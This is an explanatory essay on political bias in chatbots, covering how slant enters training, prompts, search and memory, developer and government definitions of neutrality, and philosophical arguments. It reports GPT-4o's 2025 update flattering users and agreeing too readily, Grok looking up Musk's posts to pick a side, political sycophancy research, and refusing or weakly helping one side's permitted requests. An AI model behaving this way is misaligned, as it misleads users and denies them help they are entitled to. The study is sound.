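# Political Neutrality in Language Models: Whether It Can Be Achieved, How Bias Is Measured, and How It Is Exploited

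## How a language model comes to lean, and the words used for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok, about taxes, wars and elections, among other subjects. Political bias in these systems is a tendency of their answers to favour one side, whether a party, an ideology or a state. Slant, a more exact term, is that tendency relative to a stated reference point, such as the average answer in an opinion survey. Choosing the reference point is a large part of the difficulty in judging whether a model is neutral.

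A chatbot's answers can be slanted without anyone intending it. Developers build a chatbot in stages, and at each stage people choose texts, rate answers or write instructions. A slant can enter at five points: the text used in the first stage of training, the later training that shapes how the model answers, the standing instructions, the results of web searches, and the information the product stores about its user.

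### Where a slant can enter

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. Suppose that in this text "raising the minimum wage would" is followed more often by "lift families out of poverty" than by "cost jobs". The model then gives the first continuation a higher probability, although nobody wrote those sentences to teach a model politics.

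Developers choose which text a model is trained on and how often each source is used. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model, on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other sources because it judged Wikipedia's quality to be higher. Any slant in Wikipedia would therefore have had more influence on the model. Most developers do not disclose their training data. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports a general understanding that they have scraped most of the internet outside paywalls, and that models lean towards the outlook of American English because so much of the text is in it. When Meta released its Llama 4 model in April 2025, it similarly wrote, in a post quoted by 404 Media, that leading models had historically leaned left because of "the types of training data available on the internet".

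Meta's explanation leaves out the next stage, post-training, where developers have much more direct control. After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chatbot. Typically the developer first trains it on example conversations and then on preferences. Raters compare different answers to the same request and mark the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) describes both steps for OLMo 3, whose makers publish its training data. The model's main pretraining collection is about 4 terabytes. The example conversations are about 3 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of that, but they show the model how to respond.

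So it matters who rates the answers and by what rules. Snoswell cites a Business Insider investigation which reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". A rater with those instructions would mark down different answers from a rater told to look out for racial stereotypes, and models trained on their ratings would diverge.

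A model's leanings also depend on what its training rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the signals it trained on. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later wrote that several changes, including the use of clicks, may together have caused the problem. The episode was not specifically about politics, but the same mechanism easily applies there, since people who like to hear their own views back will tend to approve of answers that repeat them.

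Researchers disagree about whether pretraining or post-training contributes more to a model's lean. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that bias for and against countries originates in post-training, contrary to the common assumption that models inherit it from text. Ceron and colleagues, who study domestic policy, think the link between data and political stance is already in place after pretraining. Some developers publish versions of a model from before and after post-training, which at least allows a direct comparison.

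The remaining points of entry leave the trained model unchanged and alter the material it works from. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. In early July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new one, which included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in the magazine Fortune, in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that users soon complained of a turn to the right. One had received an answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental". These complaints don't establish whether Grok's answers had shifted overall, because nobody had put the same questions to the old and new versions side by side. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune that a new system prompt can change behaviour quickly, without a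 full update of the model. Anthropic, by contrast, uses Claude's system prompt to include explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on its website.

Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and any slant in the pages they find can affect the answer. Grok again provides an unusual example. Soon after the release of Grok 4, also in July 2025, the programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The record of its steps shows that it searched X, Musk's social network, for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) reproduces, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. xAI then added a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis.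 The case involved more than one stage, since Musk's opinions came in through search, the model's reasoning led it to look for them, and xAI made its fix in the prompt.

Personalisation, the last point of entry, is the hardest for an outsider to observe, because it differs from one user to the next. ChatGPT keeps a memory of each user. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process now condenses past chats into a picture of the person, so that someone who once mentioned being vegetarian gets suitable recipes without having to repeat it. A remembered political remark could shape later answers in the same way. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared how three fresh ChatGPT accounts answered the same questions after one had built up memories of a Republican voter, another had built up memories of a Democratic voter, and the third had been kept without memory.

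A language model may lean toward a user's politics even when the user discloses only a political identity. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from the one in which the user states an opinion. When given only an identity, the model has to infer what such a person believes before it can lean that way.

A researcher who sends questions to a model with no system prompt, search or memory is not testing the product that most people use. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) excludes web search from the company's own test because separate systems retrieve and select the sources.

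### Four faults that go by the name of bias

People who accuse a chatbot of bias may have quite different faults in mind. Suppose a chatbot's answers favour raising the minimum wage in the United States.

A model may get a fact wrong, for example by saying that no study has ever linked a higher minimum wage to lost jobs. That is false, since economists have published evidence on both sides, and a reader can check it without settling any political question. Because models make mistakes on every subject, their mistakes are evidence of a slant only if they mostly help the same side.

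A model may state an opinion as its own: "I believe Congress should raise the minimum wage, because nobody who works full time should be poor." That sentence contains no factual error. The objection is that the question depends partly on values, and that a single system is giving the same opinion to a very large number of people who may have asked only for information.

One-sided coverage is harder to catch. The chatbot might describe higher pay, lower staff turnover and less need for public benefits, but leave out employers' costs, prices and the risk to the least skilled workers. Every sentence could be true without any of them stating an opinion. OpenAI likewise warns that slant can exist "even when individual facts are correct". Besides omissions, Fu and colleagues count loaded contrasts, hedges that weaken only one side's claims, and answers that ignore the trade-offs and treat one position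 as the only defensible one. None of this applies when a user asks for the best case for a rise, because that user wants one side and should get it.

A model can also lean by helping one side more willingly than the other. Suppose two students ask for a debate speech, one in favour of the rise and one against. The first gets a page of worked argument, and the second gets a few weak lines with a warning that the subject is controversial, or a refusal. Either reply might seem acceptable alone, so the fault appears only when the two are compared. Anthropic tests its own models for this with paired prompts, in which a tester sends two requests on one topic from opposed political sides and compares the answers. Unequal help need not follow party lines. Snoswell mentions that the Chinese model DeepSeek censors discussion of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in 1989.

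Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place. A model trained never to voice an opinion may still give lopsided coverage. A model that declined every political question would pass any check for opinions but would be useless to both students.

### Neutrality, objectivity and sycophancy

Neutrality means not favouring one political viewpoint over others. Objectivity is the wider aim of following the evidence rather than anyone's preferences. On many questions, the same answer satisfies both. They conflict when the evidence favours one side, because an objective answer then helps that side and a strictly neutral one would have to hold back. The xAI documents that Snoswell describes include both aims. Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, but it should also avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Someone has to decide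 which debates are like that, and people may dispute the decision on political grounds.

Even-handedness is a narrower standard and easier to test. It requires a model to give opposed requests equal help, depth and quality. A model can meet it without being neutral, for example by writing both students equally good speeches and then telling each that it personally supports the rise. Developers choose among these standards and combine them in different ways. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes a post in which Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

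Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's apparent beliefs or wishes. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is flattery or excessive assent, from perspective sycophancy, which is mirroring the user's outlook. A chatbot can mirror an outlook without expressing agreement, for example by summarising a news story in conservative terms for a conservative. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a value judgement, and some people would consider it good service.

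Sycophancy also means that a model's slant can vary from user to user. A chatbot that encouraged every supporter and every opponent of a higher minimum wage might be close to the middle on average, even though hardly any of its users had received a balanced answer.

### Whose left and whose right

In most studies, "left" and "right" mean the American parties and their voters. Fu and colleagues study only the United States and describe users by nine types from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ranging from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". OpenAI took many of its test topics from the platforms of the major US parties and began with conversations in American English.

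The same policy position can fall at different points on the left-right scale in different countries. Support for a tax-funded health service open to everyone puts an American politician well to the left, while British Conservative governments have run such a service for decades. In the United States, the push for a higher minimum wage comes mostly from Democrats. In Denmark and Sweden, the law sets no general minimum wage, and trade unions have fought to keep it that way because they prefer to settle wages by collective bargaining. A chatbot that recommended a legal minimum wage would look left-wing to an American and at odds with organised labour to a Dane.

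Political terms also vary in meaning between countries. An American "liberal" is left of centre, but "liberal economic policy", one of the eight policy areas that Ceron and colleagues examine, refers to free markets. They took their test statements from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, in seven European countries. They call the left–right axis a simplification and point out that the centre is itself an ideological position. A model that is midway between the American parties therefore still has a political position, which may seem strange to a voter in another country.

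Some bias, such as favoring China or France in a dispute between countries, is neither left nor right. Bladon and Bent test for this kind by asking models which of two countries acted more justifiably in a border skirmish or a cyber attack.

Can a language model be neutral when people choose its training texts, its raters and its instructions? If one were neutral, how would anybody know, without an unbiased model to compare it with? And if models lean, who benefits: the companies that build them, the governments that pressure those companies, or the propagandists who have learned to publish material that models will pick up?

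## What developers promise and governments require

Chatbot developers, and governments that buy or regulate chatbots, have written down how they expect models to handle political subjects. These documents show what each developer or government means by "neutral", and the meanings differ enough that a model could satisfy one document and violate another. They are not evidence of how any model behaves.

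### The developers' commitments

OpenAI promises objectivity as a starting point that users can change. Its *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) describes ChatGPT as "objective by default", especially where political or cultural viewpoints compete, and also describes settings for tone and personal instructions. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2023 that neutral means different things to different people. If so, no single default can satisfy everyone, and user settings are one way to accommodate those differences.

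The details are in the Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under the principle "Seek the truth together", the model should help people make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the model should put OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds a product on it, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the document. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules, which users can override, so someone who asks for a strongly conservative reading of the news should get one.

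In its own testing, OpenAI counts five things as political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the stance in the user's question, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing a political question without a valid reason. The model may follow a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same. This is hard to reconcile with customisation, because a user who has told ChatGPT to talk like a partisan has asked for something close to amplification. OpenAI replies that the settings "don't change the facts", but coverage could still be one-sided.

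In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and it should be accurate and comprehensive, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and treat a range of views with respect. It should represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. For that last task Anthropic borrows the Ideological Turing Test, which Claude passes if people on each side would recognise and support its description of their views.

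Since early 2024 Anthropic has also trained its models towards written character traits by rewarding answers that fit them better. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising. This is in tension with the promise to make the best case for most viewpoints, because a persuasive essay is meant to change minds, and only Anthropic can say how much change is undue. A third is to present data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset", which conflicts with the promise of accuracy when a user believes something false. Anthropic calls the process experimental and keeps revising the traits.

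The commitments cover Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build on Claude through its programming interface can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. For example, a magazine with a political line could offer its readers a version of Claude that reflects that line.

Google's published approach to Gemini, like OpenAI's approach, is for the chatbot to present several points of view on contested political subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. Elon Musk has instead promised that Grok will be "truth-seeking", which puts accuracy before balance. The results then depend on who decides what is true. In July 2025, Grok searched for Musk's own posts, in effect making him the authority, although this was unplanned. Arya, the chatbot from Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, is openly conservative. Its users know which way it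 leans, unlike users of a model that has a political leaning but is described by its maker as objective.

### The American rules on buying AI

The United States has no general law on the politics of chatbots, but it has rules about which ones its agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, and that was published in the Federal Register, allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

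The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. They must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and admit uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The principle of ideological neutrality requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids slanting their answers to promote "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt called for those judgments or the user has ready access to them.

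The order bans encoding ideological judgments only when it is done "intentionally", and it exempts judgments that the user asked for or can easily see. A model that leaned left only because of its pretraining text would not break this ban, though an official could still find that it was not a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Vendors can also meet the rule on ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so it is partly a disclosure rule. A model like Arya might be open enough to satisfy that rule but still not qualify as "nonpartisan".

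The order's account of what is wrong with current models is one-sided. Its definition of DEI covers both distorting facts about race or sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. All three of its examples concern progressive excess: a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, one that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups, and one that ruled out "misgendering" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

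The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance. Its director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) on December 11, three weeks late. The guidance repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with another government's regulations, which would cover changes made for the EU as well as filters built for China.

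The guidance sets no score that a neutral model must reach. Agencies judge largely from documents that vendors supply, and Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The penalties are more definite. Agencies should treat the disclosure terms as material to payment so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The order then requires the vendor to pay for decommissioning the model. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

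The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied, and named DEI as a forbidden dogma. The June draft removed the mention of DEI and required contractors to ensure compliance, not just make commercial efforts. It also listed ways ideological content might enter a model, including the choice of training data, later training, system prompts and reference documents. The government could test a model unannounced against its own benchmarks, which the government had to disclose only if it cited bias as grounds for action against the contractor.

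Contractors objected that nobody could deliver this. Many of them resell or build on models that other companies trained. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes one industry coalition that told GSA such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

GSA largely gave way in the version it issued at the end of September 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA removed the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a term whose meaning is unclear, and may suspend a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the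 affected order.

The clause took effect on October 19 but is still provisional. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause's softer wording doesn't repeal the executive order, which still binds agencies. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that the changes "reflect how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

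### China's requirement of political alignment

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023, require chatbots offered to the public to uphold the "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral. These are twelve official values that range from prosperity and democracy to patriotism and friendliness. The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also call for accurate content and for steps against discrimination by ethnicity, belief or sex, but they treat political disloyalty as a more serious fault than this kind of bias.

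China requires providers whose services could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. A technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. This second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer cannot pass by having the model avoid politics altogether. The American guidance has nothing this exact, perhaps because checking whether an answer matches an official position is much easier than checking whether it is neutral.

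### Where the definitions conflict

| Text | What counts as bias | Who judges | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commitments | Dismissing or amplifying the user's politics, voicing opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | OpenAI | OpenAI adjusts later models |
| Anthropic's commitments | Unequal help for opposed requests, unsolicited opinions, loaded terms | Anthropic, though outsiders can rerun its published test | Anthropic revises its training and system prompt |
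| US order and budget office guidance | Untruthful answers, manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas", hidden partisan judgments | The purchasing agency, largely from the vendor's documents | A chance to correct, then possible termination at the vendor's cost |
| GSA clause of October 2026 | Too little effort at accuracy and objectivity, "unsolicited ideological content" | The government, with tests of its own choosing | Possible suspension or termination, with capped costs |
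| China's 2023 measures | Departures from official values, threats to the state or national unity, discrimination | Regulators, after the provider's own assessment | Removal of the content, retraining, possible suspension of the service |

The American order's requirements for accuracy and balance can conflict. A federal employee might ask a model whether employers in the United States discriminate by race. Economists have sent out matched job applications and found that those with distinctively Black names get fewer replies. Truth-seeking requires the model to report this. An official applying the order's definition of DEI could object that the answer incorporates the concept of systemic racism. The model would probably have to leave out evidence to satisfy that official.

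The two companies try to avoid the problem by limiting when their models must be balanced. Anthropic requires balance where consensus is lacking, and OpenAI where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Both limits are sensible, but neither company explains how to decide whether consensus exists or whether a viewpoint is legitimate.

OpenAI lets users override its objective default, and the White House order similarly exempts judgments that the user prompted. Both treat bias as something done to a user without consent. China's measures make no exception for user requests, so asking for a dissident's view does not lift the requirement to uphold core socialist values.

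### The objection that governments will push models their own way

Critics of the American order fear that the government will use a rule against ideology to impose one. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for refusing to work with a company over content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much less open to political use than the drafts, but that an official could still use it "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

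Deleting "such as DEI" removes the most openly partisan phrase and lets the officials in power decide what "ideological dogma" means. A Democratic administration could use the same words against a different set of answers.

The administration's main answer is that the order is limited. The order, as published in the Federal Register, states that the federal government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work, and it applies only to what agencies buy. It tells the Office of Management and Budget to avoid over-prescription, allow for technical limitations and give vendors latitude in how to comply. A buyer may reasonably set standards for what it pays for, and these limits distinguish the American rules from China's, which apply to chatbots offered to the general public.

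These protections are weaker than they seem, however. A developer that sells the same model to agencies and to other customers may find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain two versions. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), Trump went beyond procurement when he signed the order and encouraged "all American companies" to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology".

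## Whether a neutral model is possible

Developers and governments disagree about what neutrality requires, and some researchers doubt that any model could be strictly neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be fully neutral, but that developers can approximate neutrality and that the attempt is worthwhile.

Some of their reasons are technical. Training can slant a language model, and because the model chooses its words partly at random, even one that was balanced on average could give a particular user a lopsided answer. Better engineering might reduce these faults, but it would not affect the philosophical reasons: a commitment to neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility, the political middle is itself a position, and inaction tends to help the stronger side. Fisher and colleagues add that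 nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot observe a developer's intentions.

### Neutral aims, neutral effects and equal treatment

Philosophers developed most of these arguments while debating whether a state may favour one idea of the good life over another. Fisher and colleagues apply them to AI developers too. The cases differ because a state can tax and punish people who disagree with it, whereas a dissatisfied user can switch chatbots. They are more alike when a few chatbots serve most of the public, or when a government chooses one for its staff.

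The political philosopher Alan Patten distinguishes three kinds of neutrality in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). One of them, neutrality of intentions, concerns why a state adopts a policy. Patten's example is a legislature that gives the majority religion official status only to strengthen the state's authority. The legislators favour one religion without judging which is true. Similarly, a company might make its chatbot gentler on the governing party only to protect its sales, which would slant the answers even though the company had no political aim.

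Neutrality of effects requires that a policy leave no side better off than its rivals, relative to some baseline. Almost nothing passes this test, and even accurate information about polling hours could help the party whose supporters were less likely to know them. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a model that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality usually set neutrality of effects aside.

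Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which means giving rival sides equal help. Suppose a council opens a field to any team sport. Softball players fill it, but the town has too few cricketers to form a team. The council has treated both groups equally, although the results are unequal. Even-handedness in chatbots is the same idea. It is practical to test because a tester can compare the help that two sides receive without knowing the developer's motives or tracking how users vote.

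### The middle, the contested questions and silence

The midpoint between two sides is itself a position, and it may not be equally far from everyone, as Iwasa shows in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010). Suppose two people want a public good in amounts of −4 and 6 on some scale. A government that supplies 1 is 5 away from each. If a third person wants exactly 1, the same policy fully satisfies that person but still leaves the others 5 away. No amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion, but nobody wants 1,000. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would be impartial but useless.

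Stray and colleagues propose a definition that rules this out. They ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and discard the answer if another one would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other. The remaining answers form what economists call a Pareto frontier. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores, the most neutral answer on the frontier is the one with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Suppose a refusal scores 30% with each side, a two-sided answer 68% with each, and a partisan answer 75% with one side and 45% with the other. The refusal has no gap, but it is discarded because both sides prefer the two-sided answer. The partisan answer is on the frontier but has a gap of 30 points. The two-sided answer is also on the frontier and has no gap, so it is the most neutral of the three, and the model can give it without adopting either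 position or the midpoint between them.

Neutrality does depend on values, but Patten does not think this objection is damaging, because people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. In Patten's account, the reason is that everyone should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. That is a weighty reason, though other reasons can outweigh it, and it means nobody can demand neutral treatment for a view that would deny others the same opportunity. Iwasa would reply, correctly, that a theocrat or a Stalinist does not accept this starting point. Neutrality of this kind is therefore possible only among people who accept some common ground.

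Deciding which questions count as contested is also a political act. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, notes that gun control divides Americans but that Danes barely debate it. For a question with two positions, Rystrøm measures disagreement by multiplying together the shares of the population that hold each position, then multiplying the result by four. An even split scores 1, and a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36. Someone still has to choose which population to measure and how high a score makes a question contested. Same-sex marriage, for example, might count as settled among Democrats and contested among Republicans. Models may also fail to recognise divisive questions unaided. Rystrøm tested Delphi, an early model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgements, and found no relation between its uncertainty and how divided Americans were.

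A published rule would stop a developer from deciding case by case, though the choice would still be political. Under the rule that Stray and colleagues suggest, an answer with room for four positions should include the position of any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. Inclusion depends on the size of the group and not on the merit of its ideas, which limits the developer's discretion but also means that a falsehood qualifies if enough people believe it.

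Declining to answer can help one side of a dispute. Iwasa repeats an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz discussed in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two children ask their father to take sides in a dispute, and if he stays out of it, the older and stronger child will win. A chatbot that refused to discuss allegations against a sitting president would similarly help the president, and Fisher and colleagues warn that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Raz concluded that the father may be neutral and still be unfair to the weaker child. On that reading, the example is a reason to put fairness above neutrality in some cases, but it does not prove that neutrality is impossible.

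Another of Raz's examples is harder to answer. Uruguay has no dealings with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but it could supply a useful commodity that only one of them lacks. Whether withholding the commodity hinders that side depends on the baseline used for comparison, and Raz held that there are always rival baselines and no rational grounds for choosing among them. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that the warring parties' reasonable expectations provide a baseline. Iwasa objects that expectations vary too.

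Expectations for chatbots are sometimes clear. If a chatbot normally writes persuasive essays on request, refusing one side's request denies it a service that the other side receives. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets separate standards for different kinds of political prompt, accordingly treats refusal to engage with a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality. Expectations are less helpful for deciding what a model should volunteer when someone asks an open question.

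Fisher and colleagues defend approximating neutrality by citing Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reports that Raz thought a state could not even approximate neutrality. The two positions are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a chosen reference point. A tester who states a reference point can rank two models by their distance from it, even if neither will ever reach it. The ranking might reverse if the tester used German voters as the reference point instead of American ones.

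### Eight approximations and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality, which apply to a single answer, a whole system or the full range of available models.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information | Confusion, or apparent approval of whatever fact it mentions |
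| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable views | Long answers, false balance, disputes over what is reasonable |
| Single answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it | The slanted answer can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks | No tailoring, and the common answer may be slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's politics | Users hear fewer opposing views |
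| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The model can sway even users who know its leanings |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers, more unsafe models |

The researchers rate each approximation, by their own judgement, on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user control. Other people might rate the approximations differently.

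An approximation of neutrality can succeed at one level and fail at another. A refusal favours nobody in a single conversation, but a model that refuses only conservative requests is biased as a system. An openly partisan chatbot such as Gab's Arya gives slanted answers but adds variety to the market. Fisher and colleagues note that most models lean the same way, so diversity would not currently produce much balance. To help users choose, they propose a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries.

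### When balance conflicts with truth

Some political disputes concern facts. Human activity is causing climate change, and an answer that gave denial equal space would mislead the user. Because American opinion on the question divides along party lines, the accurate answer will please one side more than the other.

One solution is proportional coverage. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of xAI's online encyclopedia with Wikipedia, defines a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints proportionally, without exaggerating fringe views or stating seriously contested claims as fact. This works well if coverage is proportional to the evidence or to expert opinion, but making it proportional to public opinion would give climate denial much more space.

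Stray and colleagues limit their definition to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude questions of fact, such as whether climate change is occurring. They expect that seeking approval from both sides would still discourage falsehoods, since opponents object to misleading arguments, but they leave this for future research. However, a model trained for equal approval might also learn to leave out true statements that one side dislikes.

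Debates about tariffs involve both facts and values. Economists who studied the American tariffs of 2018 found that buyers in the United States bore almost the whole cost, but that doesn't settle whether protecting steel towns or relying less on foreign suppliers is worth that cost. Party positions also change. Republican leaders mostly defended free trade before Donald Trump, so a model that had criticised tariffs in the same words for twenty years would have gone from agreeing with them to contradicting them.

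Giving both sides can also look absurd. Fisher and colleagues turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave many-sided answers to 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered 64.6% directly. The declaration forbids slavery and torture, and no sensible standard requires a model to argue for either. But it also includes a right to paid holidays, which people reasonably disagree about, so some of Claude's many-sided answers may have been appropriate.

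Under Patten's limit on neutrality, slavery is different because its defenders deny other people the freedom that neutrality exists to protect. Ceron and colleagues similarly call real neutrality impossible because giving every opinion equal room could violate constitutions or human rights. That is a good argument against neutrality towards all views, but not against neutrality between, say, supporters and opponents of a carbon tax.

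In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. Honest models reject false claims about climate and vaccines, which Hagendorff says are more common on the far right. Harmless models avoid prejudice and exclusion, but developers don't similarly instruct them to honour loyalty, authority or tradition.

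The point about harmlessness is a persuasive description of what developers have chosen, but they could choose differently. People disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion, for example, consider it a grave harm, and a model trained on their understanding of harm would not lean left on that issue. The claim about honesty is easier to test.

### Whether training for truth produces a lean

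Reward models score answers during post-training so that a chatbot learns to produce the kind that scores well. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, then checked whether the models also scored left-wing statements higher than right-wing ones.

They used four collections of truths and falsehoods: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They trained models of three sizes on each collection, five times each with different splits of the data. For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

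In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used a different method, a voting advice questionnaire, and similarly found that larger models agreed more with left-leaning German parties.

The lean was small in the reward models trained on truth. In a statistical model that also accounted for topic, their main term for political leaning was −0.050 (negative numbers favour the left), compared with −0.516 for three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Reward scores have no natural unit, so the tenfold difference is only a rough guide, but it suggests that ordinary preference training contributes much more to the lean than training for truth does.

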